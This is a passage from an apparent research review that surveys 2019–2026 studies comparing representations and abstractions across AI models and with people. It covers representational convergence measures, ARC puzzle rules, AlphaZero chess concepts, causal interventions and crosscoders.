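They suggested several reasons for convergence. Fewer representations can support many tasks than can support one, larger models are better at finding the best representation, and training tends to favour simple solutions. They also gave a mathematical argument about an idealised system that learns which observations tend to occur close together. In such a system, the similarity of observations a and b is, up to a constant,

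K(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))],

where P(a, b) is the probability that they occur together. If dogs and leads occur together four times as often as they would by chance, their similarity is log 4. Now suppose that every event in the world has exactly one image and one sentence. The images of two events then occur together exactly as often as the sentences do, so a system that learns from images and a system that learns from text end up with the same similarities.

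*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) proves that models trained separately on two kinds of data learn the same representation, up to a rotation, if both kinds depict the same world and the pairs that training treats as related come from the same states of that world.

Real images and sentences don't correspond this neatly. Huh and colleagues noted that the experience of watching a total solar eclipse is hard to put into words, and that a belief in freedom of speech is hard to photograph. They expected the amount of information that images and text share to limit agreement, and found that more detailed captions raised the score.

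### Correcting for chance

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, February 2026) showed that larger models can appear more similar just because they are larger. One reason is that the CKA score expected by chance rises with the number of units per layer. Another is that researchers usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two 12-layer models have 144 pairs of layers to compare, while a 24-layer model and a 32-layer model have 768, so the larger models are more likely to get a high score by chance.

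Their correction works as follows:

1. Shuffle the captions so that each image has a random one, recalculate the score for every pair of layers, and keep the highest.
2. Repeat this many times and find the threshold τ that only about 5% of these scores exceed.
3. If the real score s is above τ, replace it with (s − τ)/(1 − τ). Otherwise replace it with zero.

For example, a score of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5 becomes 0.2.

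Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 images and captions from Wikipedia. CKA's correlation with the language models' capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation fell similarly for other measures based on the whole arrangement, but stayed near 0.85 for mutual nearest neighbours. The distances to the nearest neighbours also did not match between models. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed the Aristotelian Representation Hypothesis, that models converge only on which things are close to each other.

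### Larger collections and finer distinctions

*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, April 2026) also questioned the evidence from neighbours. If a collection of 1,024 images contains only two cars, any two models that can recognise cars will probably make those cars nearest neighbours, even if the models use quite different features. In a collection of millions, the vision model might match a car with another seen from the same angle, while the language model might pick a caption about the same make of car.

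Koepke and colleagues kept the original 1,024 test items but searched for their neighbours in collections of up to 15 million. The score for a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008 with k = 10, and from 0.058 to 0.001 with k = 1. Two models of the same kind, such as two language models, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 on the larger collections. When k grew in proportion to the collection, so that the neighbours were always the nearest 1%, the score for vision and language stayed stable.

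The scores on the largest collection were still far above chance. But if two representations were the same, they would match on fine distinctions as well as coarse ones. The results suggest that vision and language models share broad categories but organise the details differently.

Richer captions did not remove the difference. Koepke and colleagues used a language model to write captions of various lengths for a standard set of labelled images, and found that agreement between vision and language models stopped improving at 100–250 words. The agreement was 83–92% of that between two vision models when measured by CKA, which mainly reflects the broadest differences between inputs, but only 51–58% when measured by comparing the ranking of all distances.

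The trend with capability also weakened when Koepke and colleagues tested 55 language models on the original Wikipedia data. On four tests of knowledge and reasoning, a line fitted to the older models predicted the newer models' agreement with vision models less accurately than the newer models' average did. The trend partly continued on tests of text prediction and common sense.

The score fell when they gave each image up to 11 valid captions. This drop reflects the measure more than the models, because a caption's nearest neighbour could now be another caption of the same image, which has no counterpart among the images.

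### Neighbours, distances and the choice of measure

Mutual nearest neighbours is local and ignores distances, while CKA is global and uses them. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) reports an attempt to separate these two differences with a global measure that ignores distances. For each model, the researchers built a minimum spanning tree, which connects all n inputs with n − 1 links of the smallest possible total length. They then counted the links that two models had in common.

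Like Gröger et al., You et al. compared 204 pairs of models and corrected for chance. Agreement on links, like agreement on neighbours, generally rose with capability, and the two measures ranked the pairs almost identically (rank correlation 0.968). You et al. concluded that convergence on which things are related extends beyond local neighbourhoods.

They then gave each shared neighbour or link less weight if the models disagreed about its length. If the lengths are d₁ and d₂, the weight is

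exp(−|ln(d₁/d₂)| / τ),

where a smaller τ makes the requirement stricter. The neighbour score kept 86% of its value with τ = 1, 39% with τ = 0.1, and 6% with τ = 0.01. The last figure sounds dramatic, but with τ = 0.01 a mismatch of just 1% cuts the weight to 37%. If we ignore the correction for chance, all three figures are roughly what we would expect if the distances differed by about 17% on average, with small differences more common than large ones. The more important result is that the growth with capability also weakened as the requirement became stricter.

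*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, October 2026) argues that these studies disagree largely because their criteria differ in strength. One criterion is stronger than another if every pair of models that passes the first also passes the second. The criteria form a lattice in which some pairs, such as exact agreement on neighbours and exact agreement on spanning trees, are not comparable. The original hypothesis implies agreement on all distances, which is near the top of the lattice, but its main evidence was agreement on neighbours, which is near the bottom.

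Suppose one model places three inputs at squared distances of 1, 2 and 4 from a fourth, and another places them at 1.26, 1.73 and 1.96. The order is the same, so the neighbour lists match, but the proportions are very different. If all the distances differ in this way, every neighbour list and spanning tree will still match, but CKA can fall. Shi and colleagues proved that this happens in a simple setting where two systems learn the same relation with different training objectives.

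Shi and colleagues also found a problem with the correction for chance, which can reverse the trend with model size. Suppose a small model has a raw CKA score of 0.50 and a threshold of 0.20, while a larger one has a score of 0.60 and a threshold of 0.45. The corrected scores are 0.38 and 0.27, so the smaller model looks more similar to the vision model. The threshold can rise this fast because it tends to follow whichever layers have the highest chance level, and these may not be the layers that match best. In one family of language models, the correction changed the trend with size from 0.68 to −0.85. When Shi and colleagues instead compared fixed layers, either halfway through the models or at the end, correcting CKA did not change the direction of the trend. So it is still unclear whether models converge on the whole arrangement.

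The evidence from spanning trees is weaker than it first appeared. A minimum spanning tree always links each input to its nearest neighbour, and these nearest-neighbour links made up about 88% of the links that the vision and language models shared. The global measure used by You et al. therefore mostly repeats a local one, which helps explain the correlation of 0.968.

Shi and colleagues attribute the fall in Koepke and colleagues' scores at least partly to a change of scale, because the ten nearest neighbours lie much closer in a larger collection. They are right, but this does not fully explain the disagreement, since pairs of models of the same kind still agreed fairly well under the same change of scale.

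### Clean captions

In November, Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) re-examined the trend with capability in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* They used mutual nearest neighbours to compare 21 language models with a vision model on several sets of captions, and tested whether agreement with the vision model correlated with scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The correlation was 0.66 for detailed captions written by people, 0.46 for short, noisy Wikipedia captions, and 0.26 for a set of short synthetic captions, which was not statistically significant. When they cut the detailed captions to about a tenth of their length, the correlation was still 0.59, so length alone does not explain the difference.

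With only 21 language models, the gap between 0.46 and 0.66 is uncertain. The trend also depended on which abilities Herbst and colleagues tested. Agreement with vision had a correlation of 0.73 with scores on a science test but no significant correlation with scores on mathematical word problems. They suggest that this is because mathematics relies less on the kind of world knowledge that images also contain.

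On the better captions, vision and language models scored just above 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for two models of the same kind. The vision and language models agreed more than the image and text parts of CLIP and SigLIP 2, which their developers trained specifically to match images with captions. On the Wikipedia data, the agreement appeared mainly in later layers, and about 100 dimensions captured most of it, although the language models' representations had between 1,536 and 5,120 dimensions.

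Herbst and colleagues used 1,024 items and k = 10, so their results mostly concern broad categories. Their study is good evidence that more capable language models agree more with vision models at that level, but it does not resolve Koepke and colleagues' objection about fine distinctions.

### What a score reveals about types

Two systems can use different types of abstraction and still get a perfect neighbour score. Suppose one system groups dog photographs by appearance, while another tracks individual dogs. The inputs are two photographs of Fido, one running and one asleep, and two similar photographs of a poodle. Both systems place each photograph closest to the other one of the same dog, so with k = 1 the score is 1.

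If Rex, who looks exactly like Fido, replaces the poodle, the first system places the image of Fido running next to the image of Rex running, while the second places it next to the image of Fido asleep. The score drops to 0, although neither system has changed. Most image collections are more like the case with the poodle, because they contain few things that look the same but have different identities or histories. Even if a collection of 1,024 images included an original painting and a perfect copy, a disagreement about those two would hardly affect the average.

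A low score can also occur when the types match. If one system groups cars by angle and another groups them by make, they will often choose different neighbours, but both are grouping by likeness. Architecture can also affect scores. *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) compares networks that process their inputs step by step and were trained on the same tasks. Their representations clustered by architecture under both SVCCA and CKA. A low score may also reflect the researchers' choice of measure.

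For each input, all of these measures also reduce the model's response to a list of numbers. An abstraction in Chollet's program-centred format might be a series of steps, and two models could produce similar lists through different steps.

Where models do converge, the cause may be people rather than the structure of the world. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) emphasises that vision-only and language-only models converge despite being trained on separate datasets, so they are unlikely to agree just because they learned from the same files. But people produced and selected most of the data in both. Koepke and colleagues say we would expect overlapping internet data to produce agreement on broad categories. Huh and colleagues note that researchers often try to build systems that resemble people, which could produce human-like representations even if other kinds of intelligence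 are possible.

Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis also predicts convergence, so these results are compatible with it, but shared data could also explain them. There is some evidence that data matters, since Kornblith and colleagues found that networks trained on two different sets of labelled images had similar early layers but not similar later ones. A stronger test of the hypothesis would use models trained on data that nobody had selected for human interest, such as raw instrument readings.

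Correlation is more useful for testing a type that someone has already thought of. To find out whether a model can represent a painting's history, the museum could give it pairs of short histories, one with a swap and one without, that end with an identical canvas on the wall. If every layer responds identically to both histories in each pair, the model has lost the distinction. If the responses differ, the model has kept some information about the past, though it may not use it when choosing what to do. A type that people lack is much harder to test for, because nobody would know which inputs to pair. The model would arrange some inputs unexpectedly, but noise or an unfamiliar concept of a familiar type could produce the same low score.

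## Comparing human concepts with those of AI systems

Agreement between two models does not show that either of them agrees with people. Researchers have compared AI systems with people more directly by checking whether a system's mistakes follow human categories, predicting brain activity from a model's activations, asking models to state the rules behind their answers, and teaching people concepts taken from an AI system. None of these studies was designed to find a missing abstraction type, so applying their results to that question requires some interpretation.

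The islanders could learn "snow" from experience, but a mind that only groups things by likeness could never learn "Fido" that way. This suggests that to show a learner lacks an abstraction type, a study would first have to give it enough information to make the distinction, since otherwise its senses might be at fault. The learner would then have to keep failing however many examples it received, because if more examples solve the problem, it only lacked a concept. It would also have to fail in the same way on other concepts of that type.

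### Mistakes that cut across human categories

Boggust, Bang and colleagues (2025), in *Abstraction Alignment*, compare a system's uncertainty with a written hierarchy of human concepts. An image classifier gives each possible label a probability. Adding up the probabilities of related labels gives the probability of a broader category. For example, the probability of "flower" is the sum of those for poppy, rose, tulip, orchid and sunflower. If most of the classifier's uncertainty disappears at the broader level, it mostly confuses labels that people group together. Boggust and colleagues measure this drop in uncertainty using entropy.

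Suppose a classifier gives three labels probabilities of 60%, 20% and 20%, which is an entropy of 1.37 bits. Grouping the labels into broader categories can lower the entropy. If all three are kinds of tree, it falls to zero, because the classifier is certain that the picture shows a tree. If they belong to three unrelated categories, it stays the same. If they are shark (60%), whale (20%) and dolphin (20%), it falls by only 0.40 bits, because the hierarchy puts sharks with fish, and whales and dolphins with aquatic mammals.

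Boggust and colleagues applied this method to a small classifier trained on CIFAR-100, a set of tiny pictures in 100 classes. Most of its mistakes did not follow the hierarchy. The classifier had learned to separate pictures by visual features such as colour, whereas the hierarchy mostly reflects biology and how people use things. For instance, the classifier might confuse an elephant with a mushroom because both are grey.

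The result is good evidence that the classifier's concepts differ from those in the hierarchy, but not that the classifier lacks a type of abstraction. The difference could be described as one of type, since biologists group animals by common ancestry and the classifier groups them by likeness. But gills and blowholes are barely visible in such small pictures, so the classifier may not have had the information it needed. The hierarchy also records formal knowledge, not the mistakes people make, and someone glancing at a blurred picture would probably confuse a shark with a dolphin too.

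Written hierarchies can also conflict with each other. Four medical experts used the method to examine the labels in a hospital dataset and found that the dataset's classification of diseases did not always match the World Health Organization's. They also found known problems in the WHO's hierarchy, some of which the WHO had recently corrected.

### Brain activity and language models

Comparing a model with human brain activity does not require a written hierarchy. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis et al., 2025) reviews 25 studies that used fMRI, a type of brain scan. In 22 of them, researchers gave the same material, such as a recorded story, to a person in a scanner and to a model. They then fitted a linear rule to predict the person's brain activity from the model's activations, and usually scored the rule by the correlation between predicted and actual activity.

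In their review, López-Cardona and colleagues conclude that brains and models may share abstract structure, and that models tend to match brains more closely as they become larger and more capable. But the evidence on size is mixed. One study in the review compared trained models with untrained ones of the same design. When the study controlled for the number of dimensions, the advantage of larger models shrank or reversed. Another found that models trained on 100 million words, a realistic amount for a child, matched brain activity almost as well as models trained on billions.

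These scores are even less informative about abstraction types than about concepts. A linear rule can recover a sentence's topic or a word's identity from both systems without showing how either system uses that information. For example, a person and a model might both represent that a story mentions Fido, while only the person keeps track of which dog he is.

### The rules behind correct answers

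Puzzles can reveal more, because researchers can ask solvers for the rule as well as the answer. Each puzzle in the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which Chollet introduced in 2019, shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The second grid in each pair is a transformed version of the first, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. ConceptARC, a simpler set based on ARC, has 480 puzzles, 30 for each of 16 concepts such as "inside and outside". *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023) reports that in early tests people solved 91% of them and GPT-4 solved 25%.

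Reasoning models have overtaken people on the original ARC puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, as Beger, Yi and colleagues point out in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* (2025). Failure on such puzzles is therefore no longer good evidence of a mismatch between human and AI abstractions, but a correct answer doesn't show which rule the model used to reach it.

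Beger and colleagues investigated this question with three models: o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. The models received each grid as rows of digits, one per colour, and had to give both a rule and an answer. For comparison, Beger and colleagues used data from an earlier study in which people saw the puzzles as images. The researchers then sorted the rules by hand into those that were intended, those that were unintended but still fitted all the examples, and those that were incorrect because they did not fit the examples.

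| Solver | Correct answers | Share of correct answers with an unintended or incorrect rule |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | about 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | about 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | about 19% |
| People | 73.0% | about 7% |

The models could also run Python code in this setting. The figure for people is lower than 91% because it counts only first attempts.

In one puzzle, the intended rule is to remove the top and bottom objects. Claude stated this rule, but Gemini proposed sorting the shapes by size, breaking ties by the digit that encodes their colour, and removing the first two. Gemini's rule fits the examples but gave the wrong answer for the test grid. In another puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle. Claude's rule was to find the digits that occur least often and return the second smallest, which also fits the examples and happened to give the right answer.

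The digits in these puzzles only label colours, so their order means nothing. Beger and colleagues replaced them with arbitrary symbols and tested a later model, GPT-5.2, on two sets of ARC puzzles. Its score fell from 77–81% to 63–67% on ARC-AGI-1, and from about 23% to 13–17% on ARC-AGI-2. The researchers suggest that the model had overfitted to the digits. Some of the drop may have another cause, such as symbols making the grid harder to read. But the model still solved most of the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles with symbols, so it cannot have relied on numerical patterns for all of them.

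A stated rule may not be the one the model used, but the models' stated rules matched their answers, right or wrong, in more than 90% of cases. On a sample of 192 rules, pairs of annotators agreed about 85% of the time, which is reasonable for this kind of judgement.

The human figure of 7% is less certain, because about 19% of people's rules for correct answers were missing or too unclear to classify. If all of these were unintended, the human share would be about 26%, nearly the same as o3's 27%. That is unlikely, but the real gap could be smaller than 20 percentage points. It is also unknown which rules people would propose if they saw only the digits.

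### Objects and cells

Most of the unintended rules differ from the intended ones in concept but not in type. For example, "the top object" and "the smallest object" both identify an object by its place in an order, though a goal that used the wrong order could still be dangerous.

The contrast between objects and cells is a better candidate for a difference of type. People's rules more often contained words such as "shape" and "line", and the models' rules words such as "cell", "row" and "value". In one puzzle, the solver has to remove specks of noise from around larger shapes, but o3 recoloured each cell according to the majority of its four neighbours. Treating a shape as one thing requires aggregation, the operation that combines parts into a whole. The rule about neighbours doesn't require it, and a system limited to such rules would be unable to represent many goals about objects.

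But o3 stated the intended rule for most of the puzzles it solved, so it was not limited to unintended ones. When Beger and colleagues gave each model 48 puzzles three times, the model's rule stayed in the same category across all three runs in only 54–56% of the cases they could compare. This suggests that the models often had more than one way to describe a puzzle, and that the problem was which description they used rather than which types of abstraction they had.

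Some rules about cells also express human concepts fairly well. In a puzzle about inside and outside, Gemini checked whether a cell touched an empty region that reached the edge of the grid. Beger and colleagues count this as a substitute for the concept of containment, but mathematicians define "outside" similarly, as the region from which one can get arbitrarily far away without crossing the boundary.

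The models also failed on some puzzles whose rule they stated correctly. Given images instead of digits, o3 solved 29.2% of the puzzles but stated the intended rule for 40.0%, and Gemini solved 5.8% but stated it for 23.5%. They often misjudged the size of the grid or put an object in slightly the wrong place. A test that scored only the answers would have underestimated how many human concepts the models captured.

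### Newer models and more examples

Beger, Yi and Mitchell (2026), in *PotARCin*, tested five newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. They wanted to know whether a model that solves a puzzle can also use its rule in other ways. For each of 400 ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, the model had to:

- write a program that carries out the rule;
- judge whether new pairs of grids follow it;
- make up a new pair that follows it;
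- repair a pair that breaks it;
- work backwards from an output grid to a possible input.

The models solved 63–89% of the ordinary puzzles but passed all five tests on 21–58%. They passed all five on 1–8% of the 50 new puzzles that the researchers made by hand.

Some of this drop is expected because a model has to pass all five tests. If the results were independent, a model that passed each test 80% of the time would pass all five only 33% of the time. Beger and colleagues did not give people the five tests, so we don't know how far human scores would fall. They also ran most of the models with little reasoning effort to save money. The results show that a correct answer doesn't guarantee flexible use of a rule, but they don't establish that people and models use different rules.

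Beger and colleagues also examined cases where a model's program was correct on the original puzzle but the model's answer in another test was wrong. On the ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, the wrong answer agreed with the model's own program only 21% of the time. They interpret this as models contradicting rules that they have stated correctly. But a fully correct program gives the right answer, so a wrong answer will normally contradict it. The 21% of cases where the two agreed are more relevant to mismatched concepts, because the model may have been consistently following a rule that fitted the original examples but was not the intended one.

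Researchers can also look at a model's activations to find out which concepts it uses. In *ConceptARC at Scale*, Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues (2026) generated 1,600 new puzzles, 100 for each ConceptARC concept. They recorded the activations of several models after each model had read three examples of a puzzle, and tested which puzzles had similar representations. Each puzzle had one label for its human concept and another for the operation it requires, such as recolouring or moving an object. The score for a set of labels is the probability that a puzzle is closer to one with the same label than to one with a different label, so random representations would score 50%.

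In the best-performing model, Qwen3.5-27B, the score for operations peaked at 73.4%, in a layer where human concepts scored 64.5%. Two puzzles about moving objects could therefore have similar representations even if one was about "inside and outside" and the other about "above and below". When Mondorf and colleagues compared only puzzles that looked alike, the score for operations was still 71.6%, so appearance does not explain most of that score.

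This is weak evidence of a mismatch with people, because the designers chose the 16 concepts, and a person solving the puzzles might also group them mainly by what to do. The model's representations contained some information about both groupings. Mondorf and colleagues acknowledge that the results are correlational and do not show that the model relies on grouping by what to do when it answers.

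Another of their experiments comes closer to the standard for a missing type, because it varied the number of examples. They trained a small network called VARC only on the new puzzles. With three examples of each puzzle, it answered 17.6% of the test grids correctly and got all ten grids right for 2% of the puzzles. With 24 examples, the figures rose to 77.4% and 58.3%. A shortage of examples therefore caused many of the failures that had looked like an inability to form abstractions.

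More examples might have helped more with some concepts than with others. With three examples, VARC did worst on "order" puzzles, where it answered 0.1% of the grids correctly. These puzzles often require comparing objects by height or some other property and rearranging them. If VARC still failed nearly all of them after thousands of examples, while another network learned them easily, VARC might lack an abstraction type that the puzzles share.

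### Chess concepts that people did not have

Chess also lets researchers ask whether humans have the concepts that AI systems use, because the best programs play far better than any person. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing any human games. Even so, *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many human chess concepts can be predicted accurately from the program's activations.

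Finding human concepts in AlphaZero is better evidence for Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis than agreement between models that learned from human text and photographs, because AlphaZero could not have copied the concepts from its data. However, the evidence comes from only one game, whose rules people invented. The researchers also searched for human concepts they had chosen in advance, so the result does not show how much else AlphaZero represents.

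Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack. They described each concept as a direction v in the space of AlphaZero's activations. If z⁺ is the activation for a case that has the concept and z⁻ the activation for a case that doesn't, v should satisfy

v · z⁺ ≥ v · z⁻

for as many pairs as possible, while using few of the network's units. They then kept only concepts that were new compared with human play and that another version of the network could learn from examples.

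In the teaching experiment, four grandmasters each saw 36–48 puzzles. They first tried some puzzles unaided, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. All four scored higher on the final puzzles than on the first, by 6 to 42 percentage points. Each stage had about 12–16 puzzles, so the smallest gain amounts to one more puzzle solved and the largest to about five.

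The published version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), describes what the grandmasters learned as "machine-unique knowledge". If that is right, the grandmasters, like the islanders with snow, lacked some of AlphaZero's concepts but could begin to learn them from a few examples, which suggests that they already had the abstraction types. The evidence is limited, though, because only four grandmasters took part, with a few dozen puzzles each, and some of their improvement may have come from practice or from easier puzzles in the final stage.

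The conclusion also covers only concepts that another network with the same design could learn. This requirement removed 97.6% of the candidates, so the experiment does not show that people could learn most of what AlphaZero represents. The rejected concepts are not evidence that humans lack certain abstraction types either, because the other network also failed to learn them. Many may have been noise or too complicated to teach with a few examples.

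### Chess concepts in deeper layers

In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues are more pessimistic about a different chess program. They conclude that its representations become increasingly alien as it gets closer to choosing a move. The program is a transformer with 270 million parameters that plays at grandmaster level without searching through possible moves. The researchers trained simple classifiers, called probes, to detect six human concepts, such as control of the centre, from its activations. The best probes were right about 80–85% of the time in early layers, but typically only 50–65% of the time by layer 15 of 18.

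A simpler explanation is that later layers have to produce a move, so they may discard information about a concept once earlier layers have used it. A person who has decided where to put a knight may also stop thinking about the reasons. In addition, the most flexible of the three kinds of probe was the least accurate for all six concepts on ordinary chess positions, which suggests the probes had too few examples to find everything the activations contained.

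Lomasov and colleagues also tested the probes on 240 positions from Chess960, a variant in which the pieces on the back row start in a random order. The accuracy of their best kind of probe fell by 4–11 percentage points. They see this as a sign that the program memorises familiar patterns instead of understanding the concepts. The program does play much worse at Chess960, which supports their view. But they had trained these probes only on ordinary chess, so the drop could be partly due to the probes rather than the program.

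They compare their results with *From Tokens to Thoughts*, in which Chen Shani and colleagues found that people and language models compress information differently. Such a difference could matter a great deal for a goal that depends on fine distinctions. But it may not be a difference in abstraction type, since two minds can both group birds by likeness even if one has a single concept for all small brown birds and the other has twenty.

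### Testing for a missing type

None of these studies meets the standard for a missing type. Schut and colleagues come closest to testing whether people lack a type, because they tried to teach the concepts to people. The preprint describes one concept that people learned and another that they did not. A failure by people is more interesting because another network had already learned every concept in the experiment. But people saw only a few puzzles per concept, so the experiment cannot show whether more practice would have been enough.

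A stronger test would give people and networks the same examples over a much longer period. If networks learned a family of related concepts while people kept failing at all of them, that would be evidence that people lack a type of abstraction. Researchers would also need to rule out the possibility that the concepts are merely too large for human memory, for instance by letting people use notes and computers.

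Researchers could test whether an AI system lacks a human abstraction type by training it on the museum's pairs of histories, with and without a swap, and asking which painting is on the wall. If the system still failed after extensive training, and also failed to track people, pets and property, it would probably lack the means to follow individuals through time.

A search for unfamiliar types of abstraction would also need new methods, because Schut and colleagues' method can find only concepts that correspond to a direction in the network's activations. If AlphaZero also had abstractions in another format, such as a multi-step procedure, this method might have missed them.

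## Causal tests and translation between concepts

Correlations and probes can find information that a network contains but never uses. To learn whether information affects the output, researchers have to change it inside the network and observe the output. The same method can test whether a network follows a particular procedure, because a hypothesis about the procedure's steps predicts the effect of each change.

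### Swapping activity between runs

Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, explain the method with a network that adds three numbers, x, y and z. A person might add x and y first and then add z. The hypothesis is that the network does the same and stores x + y at some location L. The test, an interchange intervention, has three steps:

1. Run the network on (4, 5, 6) and record the activity at L, which should stand for 4 + 5 = 9.
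2. Run it on (1, 2, 3), but replace the activity at L with the recorded activity.
3. Check whether the output is 9 + 3 = 12 instead of the usual 6.

If nothing at L affects the output, the answer stays at 6, even if a probe can read x + y from L perfectly.

A single swap is not enough. The answer here would also be 12 if L stored x + z or y + z, because each number in (4, 5, 6) is exactly 3 higher than its counterpart in (1, 2, 3). Recording from (4, 7, 9) instead gives a different answer for each hypothesis:

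| What L stores | Output for (1, 2, 3) after the swap |
|---|---|
| Nothing that affects the output | 6 |
| x | 9 |
| x + y | 14 |
| x + z | 15 |
| y + z | 17 |
| x + y + z | 20 |

Researchers repeat the swap for many pairs of inputs and report how often the hypothesis predicts the output. They rarely know where L is, so they have to search for it. A later method, distributed alignment search, allows L to be a set of directions spread over many units.

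Geiger and colleagues used interchange interventions on networks that judge how one sentence relates to another, for example whether the second follows from the first. They hypothesized that a network compares matching phrases and then combines the results. A network based on the language model BERT that was right 88% of the time partly followed this procedure, but a simpler network that was right 46% of the time did not.

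Even when a network adds small numbers, one simple hypothesis may not describe it well. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers from 1 to 10 without mistakes. Its first four layers kept the numbers separate, and by layer 11 it had added all three. In the layers between, the hypothesis that it added x and y first predicted the results of the swaps better than the other two orders did, but was only partly accurate. Combining several simple hypotheses, each for different inputs, worked better than using one for all of them. So a network that fits one simple hypothesis poorly is not necessarily doing something alien.

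A perfect fit may also be weak evidence for a hypothesis. The hypothesis that L stores the full sum passed at every layer, even those where the model had not yet added anything. Pîslar and colleagues had swapped 256 directions at once, enough to carry over everything relevant about the other input, so the model gave that input's answer.

Causal tests can also provide evidence that a model uses a familiar type of abstraction in a way people might not have guessed. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) reports that Llama, a language model from Meta, uses base-10 addition to reason about cyclic concepts. For example, to find the month six months after August, a person might count around the calendar. Addition instead gives 8 + 6 = 14, which must then be converted to February.

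The museum could use an interchange intervention to test whether its system's goal depends on the painting's history. It would record the system's internal activity during a run in which someone swaps the painting, then insert that activity into a run in which nobody does. If this changed the system's answer to "Does the museum still have the original?" but not its choice of action, the system would represent the museum's goal but not pursue it. If the system lacked this type of abstraction altogether, there would be no activity representing the painting's history to insert.

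Discovering a type that people lack would be harder, because every interchange intervention starts from a causal model that a person has written down. If every model that researchers tried failed for a network that did its task well, an unfamiliar type would become more plausible, but the researchers might also have overlooked a familiar procedure.

### Mappings that fit any model

The tests also depend on how researchers map a network's activity onto the variables in their causal model. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, any network can be matched to any algorithm for the same task if the mapping can be as complicated as necessary.

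The main assumption is that every input produces a different pattern of activity. A flexible mapping can then identify both inputs from their patterns and set the replacement activity to produce whatever output the algorithm predicts. The match then comes from the mapping and shows nothing about how the network does the task.

This also happens in practice. In one task, a model reads that Juana and Kristi found a mango and that Kristi gave it to someone, and has to continue with "Juana". The hypothesis was that the model tracks the order in which the names appear. With a flexible mapping, untrained language models with random weights matched this hypothesis 100% of the time.

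Restricting the mapping to linear functions, such as rotations, avoids this problem, and results from linear mappings matched the models' real abilities more closely. But a linear mapping can miss information that a network stores in some other form. This is the dilemma in the paper's title, and it is serious for researchers looking for unfamiliar types, who may miss them with a strict mapping but will appear to find whatever they look for with a loose one.

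Testing the mapping on new cases can reduce the problem. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, the flexible mapping failed, as we would expect if it had memorised the names instead of finding a procedure in the model.

Linear mappings can also mislead. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine a language model that correctly uses "is" after singular subjects and "are" after plural ones. They add a unit that records whether the subject is a man or a woman but has no outgoing connections, so it cannot affect anything.

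Suppose this unit reads −1 for "man" and 1 for "woman". A separate signal controls the verb and reads −0.5 for both words. The model writes "is" when this signal is negative and "are" when it is positive. A linear mapping can treat the sum of the two readings as one variable, which is −1.5 for "man" and 0.5 for "woman". The intervention gives the sentence about a man the woman's value by adding 1 to each reading, which raises the sum by 2. The verb signal rises to 0.5 and the model writes "are". This makes it look as if the model chooses the verb by gender, although the gender unit is connected to nothing.

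*Parasite Features* reports similar false findings in real models, for grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. It concludes that passing the causal test is necessary but not sufficient for a hypothesis to be faithful. A convincing study would therefore also show that the same mapping works on new kinds of input, and that equally flexible mappings fail for untrained networks and for hypotheses known to be false.

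### Dictionaries of features

Causal tests need a hypothesis, whereas dictionary methods can suggest one. A sparse autoencoder tries to rebuild a network's activity h from a long list of directions d₁, d₂, and so on:

h ≈ a₁d₁ + a₂d₂ + a₃d₃ + …

Each amount aᵢ measures how strongly a feature is present, and all but a few are zero for any one input. The list usually has more entries than the network has units, because networks seem to represent more features than they have units. Researchers then look at which inputs activate a feature and try to name it.

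A crosscoder does this for two models at once. Each feature has one amount but two directions, one in model A and one in model B. The share of the feature that belongs to A is

‖dᴬ‖ / (‖dᴬ‖ + ‖dᴮ‖),

where ‖d‖ is the length of a direction. A value near 1 means that the feature mostly helps to rebuild A, a value near 0 means that it mostly helps to rebuild B, and a value near 0.5 means that the models share it.

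The standard method favours shared features, since a feature that helps to rebuild both models' activations reduces the error twice. *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) compares an ordinary language model with a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parts for each token. It counts 18,940 shared features (82%), 3,226 found only in the ordinary model and 910 found only in the mixture-of-experts model. However, the paper suggests that the standard method overestimates shared structure when two models' activations differ a lot. The counts also depend heavily on the cut-offs, 0.3 and 0.7, because the features did not fall into three clear groups.

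*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) reserves part of the dictionary for each model. A reserved feature helps reconstruct only its own model's activations, so training does not push it to become shared. In a simulation with 2,048 known concepts, of which 102 belonged to only one model, this method found more of the 102 than a standard crosscoder but usually produced more false positives.

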